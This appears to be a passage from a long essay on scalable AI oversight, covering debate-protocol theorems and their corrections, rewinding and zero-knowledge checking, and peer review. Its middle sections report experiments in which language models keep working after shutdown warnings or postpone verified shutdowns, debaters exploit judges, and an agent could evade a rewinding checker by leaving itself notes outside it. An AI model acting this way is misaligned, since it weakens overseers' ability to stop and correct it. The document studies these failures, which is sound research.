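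She also hoped for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. They would know where to look in the primality proof, because mathematical concepts let them quickly judge a proposed lemma, but not in a search through possible factors. Such a protocol could accept a long, fragile argument when the debaters understood it well. Irving agreed and added that Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims, since otherwise mathematical tricks can make almost any problem look stable.

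### An error in the definition

The main theorem of the June 2025 paper was wrong as stated. The paper's definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given the answers to earlier ones), but the theorem needed marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim on its own). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the three original authors on the version dated 23 July 2026.

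A small case shows why the difference matters. Suppose a claim depends on whether most of three pieces of evidence are true, and all three are. Bob says that the first has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, so are the other two. He therefore gives each piece, taken alone, a 90% chance of being true, only 10 points too low. But given that the first is false, he gives the second a 0% chance, 100 points too low.

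The original definition considered only estimates that stayed close to the truth whatever the earlier answers were. Under that restriction, three answers that are each wrong 10% of the time are rarely wrong together, so the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. The theorem relied on errors shrinking in this way, by at least half at each level. But Bob can always make his errors coincide without breaking the rules, and the majority is then wrong 10% of the time. Under the corrected definition, ρ is therefore never less than 1, and no argument can guarantee that errors shrink.

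The correction is lemma incorporation. Chen, Li and Xun identified the proof's assumption about Bob's errors and replaced it with a condition that the rules of the debate could support. Like Delta's redefinitions of "polyhedron", the new definition of "stable" saves a theorem, but it does so by requiring more of an honest argument rather than by declaring the troublesome Bob irrelevant.

### Evidence that fails together

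The 2025 version also included a theorem about where stable arguments might come from. If enough independent pieces of evidence supported every human judgment, Alice could go with the majority, an error-correcting method that goes back to John von Neumann. The paper warned that nobody could verify independence just by consulting the judges. The corrected version omits this theorem.

In August 2026, a month after the correction, the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examined what happens when evidence is not independent. Its author was 14, had never worked on debate protocols, and asked for scrutiny. The post describes pieces of evidence that all depend on the same flawed source. If the source is wrong 1% of the time, three pieces that share it are wrong together 1% of the time, and so are three thousand. Three independent pieces with the same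 error rate would give a wrong majority only about 0.03% of the time. Checking the pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because each has the expected error rate.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If any two votes have a correlation of c, then n votes reduce random error only as much as a smaller number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

When c is 0.01, 100 votes are worth about 50, 1,000 are worth 91, and 10,000 are worth 99. As n grows, the result approaches 1/c, so no number of votes is worth more than 100.

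The post also gives a limit on how often a very large majority vote can fail. If each piece of evidence is wrong with probability e, the standard inequality it uses gives

failure rate ≤ v / (v + (1/2 − e)²), where v = c · e(1 − e)

The harm from correlation depends on how accurate each piece of evidence is. The 2025 theorem required pieces that were almost always right, and even perfectly correlated pieces of that quality would rarely mislead. But the paper remarked that evidence right two-thirds of the time would also suffice, given more of it. The majority of a thousand independent pieces of this weaker evidence would almost never be wrong, but with a correlation of 0.01, the majority can be wrong up to 7.4% of the time, however many pieces there are.

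This is a counterexample to using the theorem where independence is only assumed, and the post's author accepted that the theorem itself was correct. Lemma incorporation had already made the independence condition explicit, but a judge still couldn't tell whether it held. Unlike a failure of stability, a failure of independence would also threaten safety. Once a majority vote replaces the original question, the protocol may correctly establish which answer most of the evidence supports when most of the evidence is wrong.

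As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and rejecting arguments for which the limit is too high. However, a dishonest prover could get around this by first building up a clean record. Alternatively, the debaters could argue about whether the evidence is independent, but that argument would need evidence too.

Human judges can themselves be a shared source of error. Another commenter on the 2025 announcement imagined judges who believe cheerful claims and doubt gloomy ones. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can describe the same fact in both tones. If Bob predicts what the judges will say, his estimates contradict each other and Alice wins the consistency check. If he gives both versions the same probability, the judges will disagree with one of them. Irving called this a big issue. In his view, debate quickly approximates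 a much longer process of human judgment, so it can't be safe if biased judges would make that process unsafe. He was particularly worried about automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

### A limit on what better rules can do

In October 2026, the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she also says which are true. Bob either objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. If he objects and is right, Alice loses. If he picks a subclaim, he uses the structure of the argument to calculate the best odds for picking each one.

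Suppose her claim depends on what 99 published papers show:

| Alice's argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support the claim, and the majority decides | 17 | At least 17/66, about 26% |
| 50 papers support it, and the majority decides | 1 | At least 1/50, or 2% |
| All 99 papers must support it, and she says they do | 1 | At least 1/99, about 1% |

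Sensitivity, again measured by ρ, is roughly 4 for the first argument, 50 for the second and 99 for the third. Over d levels of splitting, Bob catches a liar with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch her 95% of the time. The full argument could have 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the lowest level.

This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need any of Alice's knowledge of the subject, because he only follows the odds. He therefore no longer loses in the commenter's case, in which Alice knows where the flaw is, provided that her argument passes the sensitivity test.

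Li and colleagues also proved that other rules can't do much better. They treated human judgment as a black box that a protocol can consult but not look inside. For a given argument, Bob and the judge must then consult it a number of times proportional to ρᵈ, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. When every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so they must check nearly everything.

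The result shows the difference between lemma incorporation and exception-barring unusually clearly. Beta's restriction to convex polyhedra was safe but unrelated to Cauchy's proof, while the stability condition comes from the step of the debate proof that turns a large error in the main claim into a noticeable error in some subclaim. Stability also excludes few cases that another protocol of this kind could have handled efficiently. Even the conditions that Lakatos's teacher took from the proof, by comparison, ruled out some solids that satisfy the formula.

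The theorem implies that long proofs in which every step matters, like Barnes's examples, will still take a lot of work to check under any rules that use human judgment only as a black box. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could take advantage of what Bob knows or of limits on Alice's computing power. Barnes's second hope was of this kind, because it relied on the debaters' ability to see where a flaw would be.

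### Checking a single system

Debate also assumes that one of the two systems will argue for the truth and that the two are equally able. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, thought both assumptions might be unrealistic. They propose questioning a single untrusted system about a computation that is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it change. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest rephrasing the question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. The correlated-evidence objection applies to that advice, because people who share a blind spot will give the same wrong answer.

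In October 2026, Guan, Kalai and colleagues made this kind of checking more efficient in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The system prepares a long record of every judgment its answer relies on, but doesn't send it to the checker. The checker saves the system's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. Because each restoration erases the earlier questions, the system can't adjust its later responses to fit them. Barnes and her colleagues had used saved copies in cross-examination for the same reason.

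Suppose an answer can be wrong only if more than 5% of the recorded judgments are wrong. If the answer is wrong, a checker that compares 60 random entries with what people actually say has less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. In an experiment that used an image classifier in place of human judgment, Guan and colleagues needed a median of about 76 consultations, even for a computation that consulted the classifier 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the system has storage that the checker doesn't rewind. For example, an AI agent that could leave itself notes on a website would still have a record of the earlier questions.

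Checking can also expose confidential information. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) describe an AI that uses an employee's medical records to decide whether they are fit to work at heights. The employer wants to verify the conclusion without seeing the records, but a doctor may have to see them to check the medical judgments. They prove that no protocol can keep such data private for every computation that depends on outside judgments, and that adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters have the records, the dishonest one can reveal them, and if only one has them, the other may be unable to check the claim without learning what they contain.

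They get round this by having the doctor digitally sign each judgment. The AI can then use cryptography to prove that it holds signed judgments supporting its conclusion, without revealing them. This method needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust argument, so it works even when every step is necessary. Li and colleagues' limit doesn't apply because the signatures show that the answers are genuine, so the checker doesn't have to ask for them again. But the doctor still has to make every judgment once, which is the work that doubly-efficient debate was designed to save.

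## Tests on language models, 2024–2026

An observed counterexample is harder to dismiss as implausible than an imagined one, and repeated trials show how often it occurs. But researchers can't derive its cause from a formula. The same behaviour might result from an incentive that theorists predicted, a confusing instruction or the way the experimenters counted results, and each explanation would be evidence against a different claim.

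### Working on after a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the most widely discussed shutdown experiment. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

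Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut it to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered the rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda reconstructed an earlier version of the test from Palisade's published transcripts. They ran each variant 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

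| Variant | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown first and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown message arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three variants, over 500 trials each.

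These rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately issuing the command as a failure, even if the model was only trying to save its answers first. They had also noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it thought that was how to accept shutdown, so explaining the procedure may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well in their set-up than their own wording did. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

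### Does the behaviour count?

Both groups thought the models had mostly been trying to finish the task, and Gemini's written reasoning supports this. Whenever Gemini failed to comply with shutdown despite being told to, it mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those cases it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test provided little evidence of self-preservation, and the Palisade researchers said they had never claimed to have found a drive to survive.

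A commenter replied that this explanation didn't resolve the original worry. The commenter thought the models had followed the same logic as Omohundro's chess robot, that explicit instructions had merely outweighed it, and that developers couldn't write a prompt that ruled out every other harmful action an AI might find useful.

One reply distinguished a model that resists shutdown because of its current task from one that would try to preserve itself whatever its task. The first seemed much easier to control, because developers could tell it that shutdown always takes priority. The commenter answered that a model could be dangerous without a lasting goal, since it could work out in each session that staying on was useful. The two disagreed mainly about whether plain-language instructions will keep working as models become more capable.

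Readers also disagreed about whether the original instructions were ambiguous. One compared the model to a student who is told to let anyone take their pen during a quiz but hides it anyway. The researchers preferred to compare it to a player in an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. The player might reasonably assume that getting around the announcement is the puzzle.

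The trials refute the claim that these models always shut down when told to, whatever their reasons for not doing so. They don't establish that the models value survival. Defending the first claim by calling every failure a misunderstanding would be monster-barring, like protecting Euler's formula by denying that the picture frame is a polyhedron. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't do this, and regarded the failures as a legitimate sign that unclear instructions could cause accidents.

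One of the Palisade researchers pointed out that it also matters how hard people searched. With enough attempts, somebody can probably find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behaviour. Palisade had found its first case on about the second try, but readers had no way of knowing that. Although a counterexample to a theorem is equally damaging however long it took to find, a prompt found after 10,000 attempts is weak evidence about ordinary use.

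### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

Biyani and colleagues, who include Thornley, avoided relying on one unusual scenario. They took 50 tasks each from the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorised operator.

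On average, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any collection. Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, and separately planted unauthorised requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Stopping for a planted request was a mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

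| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

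Fable 5's reluctance to obey unverified messages may explain both its 23%, which looks alarming on its own, and why it almost never obeyed a planted message. Refusing to stop isn't clearly a failure when the model has no way to check who is asking.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every refusal. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. In one benchmark test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't submitted a finished fix. The scoring also counted responses as non-compliant when the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. These made up 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose reasons the researchers classified.

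Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in the method. An agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. The test therefore covers the first of the 2015 desiderata, obeying the button, but not the second, having no incentive to keep it from being pressed. Hudson's gridworlds, by contrast, gave agents a way to block the shutdown order in advance. The models Biyani and colleagues tested also took their goals from their instructions, so the results don't show how a model would behave if training had given it a harmful goal.

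### Debates with AI judges

Many debate experiments have tested whether arguments help a weak judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges in place of people. Debate helped these judges more than consultancy, in which a single AI tries to convince the judge, but results were mixed when debate was compared with judges answering unaided. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) returned to the unstructured format that Barnes's team had replaced after debaters dodged questions.

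Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, suspected that the contest itself was a problem, because it rewards debaters for being persuasive. In their alternative, two models look for the specific point on which they disagree, and either can adopt the other's answer. They used 620 expert-level questions on which one model was initially right and the other wrong:

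| Help given to the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

The judge contributed little to the improvement. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer, right or wrong. Always believing the stronger of the two models would have given 64.6%. With more capable judges, debate did about three points better than collaboration. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the models reasoned reliably, and they didn't train the models under either method, so their results don't show whether debate would make a dishonest model honest.

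Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat consultancy only if the judge was capable enough. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they reported gains for three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and no effect for the other two. A reader questioned their measure, which averages a judge's scores on correct and incorrect answers. In one consultancy test, the judge always agreed with the consultant and was right 60.8% of the time, but it scored only 0.378, whereas random guessing would have scored about 0.49. Debate could therefore appear to help just by making judges less agreeable, and the researchers agreed that this was a problem.

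Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful advantage for debate over consultancy. On one benchmark, judges did better when they saw the proposed answers without the arguments.

However, AI judges may be poor substitutes for people. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main finding. Each human participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't affect the verdict. If this difference holds generally, experiments with AI judges will underestimate how much debate helps people.

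### When training doesn't reach the equilibrium

Theorems about debate describe an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. They don't establish whether training will find that pair. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Two players who each choose whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move can cycle through the moves forever, but this doesn't refute the theorem that random play is an equilibrium.

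Early results from training debaters were encouraging. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about long texts by having them argue against copies of themselves. This training made AI judges' answers more accurate, but training lone consultants to persuade the judges did not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* also describes a later experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised the judge's accuracy on mathematical problems, although the debaters learned to exploit the judge as well.

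Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models under prover-estimator debate. They used small models, mainly one with a billion parameters, and questions about long passages. Larger models acted as the final judge. The estimator learned from the squared error

(y − p)²

where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the judge considers the subclaim true and 0 if not. An estimator that always says 50% has an error of 0.25 whatever the truth, so it avoids large mistakes without providing any information.

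The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were close to 50% at every level. The prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and its average reward remained negative or near zero. Guan and Hou describe the agents as settling into degenerate or uninformative strategies. But the prover had barely changed from its starting model, which suggests it hadn't learned much of any strategy.

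Guan and Hou stress that their results don't refute the prover-estimator framework, and blame a mismatch between its incentives and the way language models learn. Their experiment can't separate this from simpler causes, such as small models and unreliable verdicts from the judge. It also changed the rules of the game by training the estimator directly on the judge's labels. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's version, the estimator gains exactly what the prover loses.

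### A safety case with separate assumptions

Buhl and colleagues had already kept the question about training apart from the question about equilibrium. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research in an offline data centre, which its operators reset after each run. The argument makes four claims:

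1. Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium.
2. Near the equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small during use, because training continues.
4. So few wrong answers can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first two claims rest on further assumptions, and an experimenter can aim at one at a time:

| Assumption | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues suggest | Later result that bears on it |
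|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play well enough | A proof | The prover-estimator theorem, for stable arguments |
| Training settles down | Diminishing returns from more training | Guan and Hou's estimator kept fluctuating |
| It settles on the intended equilibrium | Evidence that the models haven't neglected strategies that would pay well | None of these experiments tested it directly |
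| Judges have no large systematic errors | Trial debates on questions with known answers | People and weaker AI judges respond differently to debate |
| Small errors don't change the verdict | None yet | Li and colleagues showed how costly checking becomes without this |

Buhl and colleagues call the third assumption a major gap and suggest that developers test it by freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly fell, this would be some evidence that neither model had been holding back a strong strategy.

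In Lakatos's terms, a failed training run is a local counterexample, because it refutes the first claim for that system without refuting the theorem behind the second. Developers would have no safety case for the system, but they would know to change the training before changing the rules of debate. If debaters won by exploiting a judge's biases, that would be evidence against the second claim. Better training could then make the problem worse by teaching debaters to exploit those biases more effectively.

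### Could the experiments have detected obfuscation?

An experiment that finds no obfuscated arguments is reassuring only if it would probably have found them if they were a problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate, Irving said that follow-on studies since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so he thought too little empirical work had got into the details. Guan and Hou's experiment has this limitation because they didn't measure obfuscation and kept debates shallow to save computing power, which excluded the long chains of subclaims where errors are easiest to hide.

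Barnes wanted experiments in which well-informed, well-trained human judges engage deeply with each debate. These would test whether a protocol gives the right answer very reliably, not whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting such a margin requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70%, for example, typically takes about 350 debates for each method. Irving agreed that a high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. Her team had aimed for more than 90%, and none of the methods that Jiang and colleagues tested came near that.

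If a protocol is held to a high standard of reliability, even a small experiment can show that it falls short. A 99% reliable protocol would give three or more wrong verdicts in 20 debates in only about one in 1,000 experiments. Showing that a protocol meets the standard takes more debates, since 20 correct verdicts in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Researchers also need questions on which a dishonest debater can argue plausibly. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and showing the proof only to the debaters. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach a textbook would naturally take. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for such a judgment would look like, which makes these questions a useful test of how often honest debaters can find stable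 arguments.

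## Which review practices improve research taste

Answering Pfau's question about textbook proofs requires a sense of which approach an author would naturally take. Researchers use a similar sense when they decide which safety schemes to develop, criticise or drop. This sense is part of research taste, the skill of judging which problems and proposals are worth working on before the results are in. A review practice could improve a field's papers without improving its members' taste, for instance if one gifted critic caught every mistake and nobody else learned how. Finding out whether a practice improves taste therefore requires measuring taste separately from the quality of the papers.

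### Three skills to measure

One part of taste is predicting which proposals will survive criticism. A researcher could estimate the probability p that each new proposal will survive for a year, and then take a penalty of (y − p)², where y is 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. If one proposal in ten survives, someone who answers 10% every time without reading anything has an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, so a reader with taste has to average less than 0.09.

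Another part of research taste is finding the decisive counterexample quickly. A test could time people on finding a flaw the examiners already know about. It should include sound proposals too, so that nobody can score well by objecting to everything. Suppose the test has ten flawed proposals and ten sound ones. A critic who rejects nine of the flawed proposals and six of the sound ones judges 13 of the 20 correctly, while one who rejects seven flawed proposals and one sound one judges 16 correctly.

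The ability to choose repairs that lead to further progress is the hardest part of research taste to measure, because a repair's value may not be clear for years. Examiners could test it with old cases by showing people a refuted proposal and several attempted repairs, then asking which repair held up best. The 2014 shutdown thread would make a difficult question because Soares replaced a commenter's formula with one of his own that had two new faults.

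People may have one of these skills without the others. Christiano could almost always think of some way amplification might fail, but he didn't conclude until early 2018 that the approach needed fundamentally new ingredients.

### How the practices compare

People learn more from feedback if it comes soon, identifies the mistake and is usually right. The times in this table are rough estimates:

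| Practice | Speed | What people learn about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment threads | Hours or days | One formula or step | Quality depends on who happens to read the post |
| Prize contests | Weeks or months | Which counterexample defeats an entry | Judges may apply only the counterexamples they know |
| Builder and breaker exercises | Minutes | One proposal | Nobody checks the rejections |
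| Mentoring | Minutes to weeks | A person's whole plan | Learners may copy the mentor's mistakes |
| Journal and conference review | Months | A finished paper | Reviewers often disagree |
| Retrospective community reviews | A year or more | What a piece of work led to | Enthusiasts are more likely to write them |
| Critics who join as co-authors | Weeks or months | The exact point in dispute | Both sides must be willing |
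| Machine-checked proofs | Seconds or minutes, once the proof is in formal language | One logical step | The definitions may not fit the real system |

Machine checking is the most reliable review practice, but also the narrowest in scope. Yang's *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* examines a theorem that neuroscientists cite about how animals learn from rewards. The theorem is false as people usually repeat it, because they leave out a condition that keeps the learning process within bounds. Yang used the proof checker Lean to verify a corrected version and included three counterexamples to show what goes wrong without the condition.

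A checker would also have rejected the first prover-estimator theorem, which went uncorrected for 13 months. But it would have accepted the companion theorem about independent evidence, a correct result that relied on a condition no judge could check. People who work with a checker constantly practice stating their assumptions, but the checker doesn't train them to judge which ones are realistic.

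Critics who become co-authors can work on both problems. Chen, Li and Xun fixed the theorem in a debate paper and then joined the paper as co-authors. Within three months of joining, they had published a simpler protocol with one of the original authors. This is unusually good evidence that they chose a productive repair, but it doesn't show that the collaboration improved anyone's taste, since the three may already have had excellent taste.

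### What participants say

Most of the direct evidence about builder and breaker exercises comes from people who took part in them. One entrant in the latent-knowledge contest later reviewed the report by ARC, the Alignment Research Center, and wrote that most of the report's value came from seeing the method used. Working out why a training strategy might produce a human simulator helped the entrant understand why alignment is difficult. The contest also gave junior researchers a shared problem, and some held weekend retreats to work on it. The entrant invited a friend to Berkeley to take part, and the friend later joined Anthropic.

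The entrant worried that the contest might have reduced independent thinking, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they lowered the risk. Other reviewers also praised the report, including one who had given up after a few pages. Another valued the long focus on one problem because it gave people a better idea of how quickly such research progresses.

These reviews are good evidence of what people enjoyed and remembered, but nobody tested whether entrants found flaws faster or predicted better after the contest. People who found the contest useless were also less likely to stay in the field and write a review.

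John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) guessed in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. People with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, as he had. He thought newcomers typically took about five years to reach something plausibly useful, but could get there much faster by looking for problems with their own plans.

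That summer he had trained about a dozen people in MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers. They played a version of the builder and breaker game, argued in teams, and spent three days learning to imagine how Wentworth or Yudkowsky would criticise a plan. His "very tentative and subjective impression" was that the programme saved the median participant about three years.

He based this on their project ideas, which seemed about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. But he was rating people he had trained, and he had no comparison group. Even an accurate rating would partly measure how closely their taste had come to resemble his. He also suggested that organisers could track how often people switch projects, but warned that this measure would stop working if people aimed for it.

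Several commenters objected. One, posting as evhub, didn't think the newcomers' ideas were bad and called them "entire research topics unto themselves". Radford Neal pointed out that an expert's reason for dismissing an idea may be wrong, and that a newcomer who gets used to accepting such dismissals won't notice. Neal thought a paper was easier to question than a mentor. Jan Kulveit suspected that imagining Yudkowsky's objections had on average harmed alignment research, because it pushed people towards a crude version of his concepts.

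Wentworth replied to Neal that he gave his trainees little direct feedback so that they wouldn't defer to him, and preferred that they criticise each other's plans. He had framed the exercise as imagining an adviser so that participants would keep his opinions separate from their own. In several conversations, he disagreed with a participant and was told that their imagined version of him had said the same thing. This suggests that at least one participant could predict his objections without adopting them, but the evidence is again Wentworth's own account.

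### How consistent is peer review?

Conference organisers have tested their own practice more carefully. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
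| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees accepting the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on roughly 64, so the reviewers did better than chance. But each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2021 submissions (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and again about half of the accepted list would have changed.

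An author therefore learns little from a single decision. In 2014, if one committee rejected a paper, the other had about an 82% chance of rejecting it too, compared with 74% for submissions in general.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) returned to the 2014 papers and found that half the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, the scores had no correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that were eventually published elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, so this conclusion is tentative.

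NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* describes a survey in which about half of authors said their view of their own paper had changed after they saw the initial reviews, and more than 30% said it had become more positive. Authors had also vastly overestimated their chances of acceptance. A change of mind isn't evidence that their judgment improved, since other reviewers might have told them something different.

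### When experience produces good judgment

Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that a person's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. How confident someone feels is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is sound.

The paper was a collaboration between critics. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition is often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree on many issues but mostly agreed. Their sharpest remaining differences were emotional, as Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts fail and Klein enjoyed seeing formal procedures fail.

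One of their examples meets both conditions. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents, identified the signs they were using, and designed a course that taught new nurses to recognise those signs. The nurses would have learned fairly soon from the blood tests whether a suspicion was right.

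As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Outcome data alone may therefore not be enough to correct people's confidence.

Researchers can get quick feedback on their judgment when they work with formal counterexamples. Someone who proposes a bargain to defeat a utility function can do the calculations the same day. But someone who predicts whether a training method will control an AI far more capable than any that exists can't yet check the prediction.

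### Can researchers predict results?

Ordinary AI research lies between these extremes, because experiments eventually show which ideas work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could predict the results. They described two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in language processing took part. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgment. The majority was right about 22 pairs, or 48.9%.

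Choosing the best researcher for each topic after the fact raised the score to 60.0%. This isn't evidence of skill, because each topic had about nine pairs, and the best of five people tossing coins would average about 69% on nine pairs. The researchers agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, only a little more than the 69% at which coin-tossers would agree with theirs.

Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). They counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas, but they didn't apply this rule to the people. The size of the advantage is uncertain with so few pairs, but the model scored 77% on the full set of 1,585.

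This result suggests that the task meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition. The descriptions contain clues to what will work, and the experts may have had too few chances to learn them. A researcher who saw the outcome of one such comparison every working day would need about 24 years to see 6,000.

The type of feedback also mattered. GPT-4.1 reached the 77% when trained on outcomes alone, but only 48% when trained on its own written reasons for correct predictions. A model could still give reasons and predict well if its reward depended on whether the prediction was correct. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs and trained a much smaller model. It scored 77.1% when it learned from outcomes alone, and 71.35% when it also had to give reasons and was rewarded for correct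 predictions. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

People don't learn the way language models do, but the comparison is a reason to add results to exercises that now consist only of argument. It is also a reason to doubt that publishing papers is enough to develop this kind of taste, since 68% of the experts in Wen and colleagues' study had published on the topic they judged.

### Rejections that nobody checks

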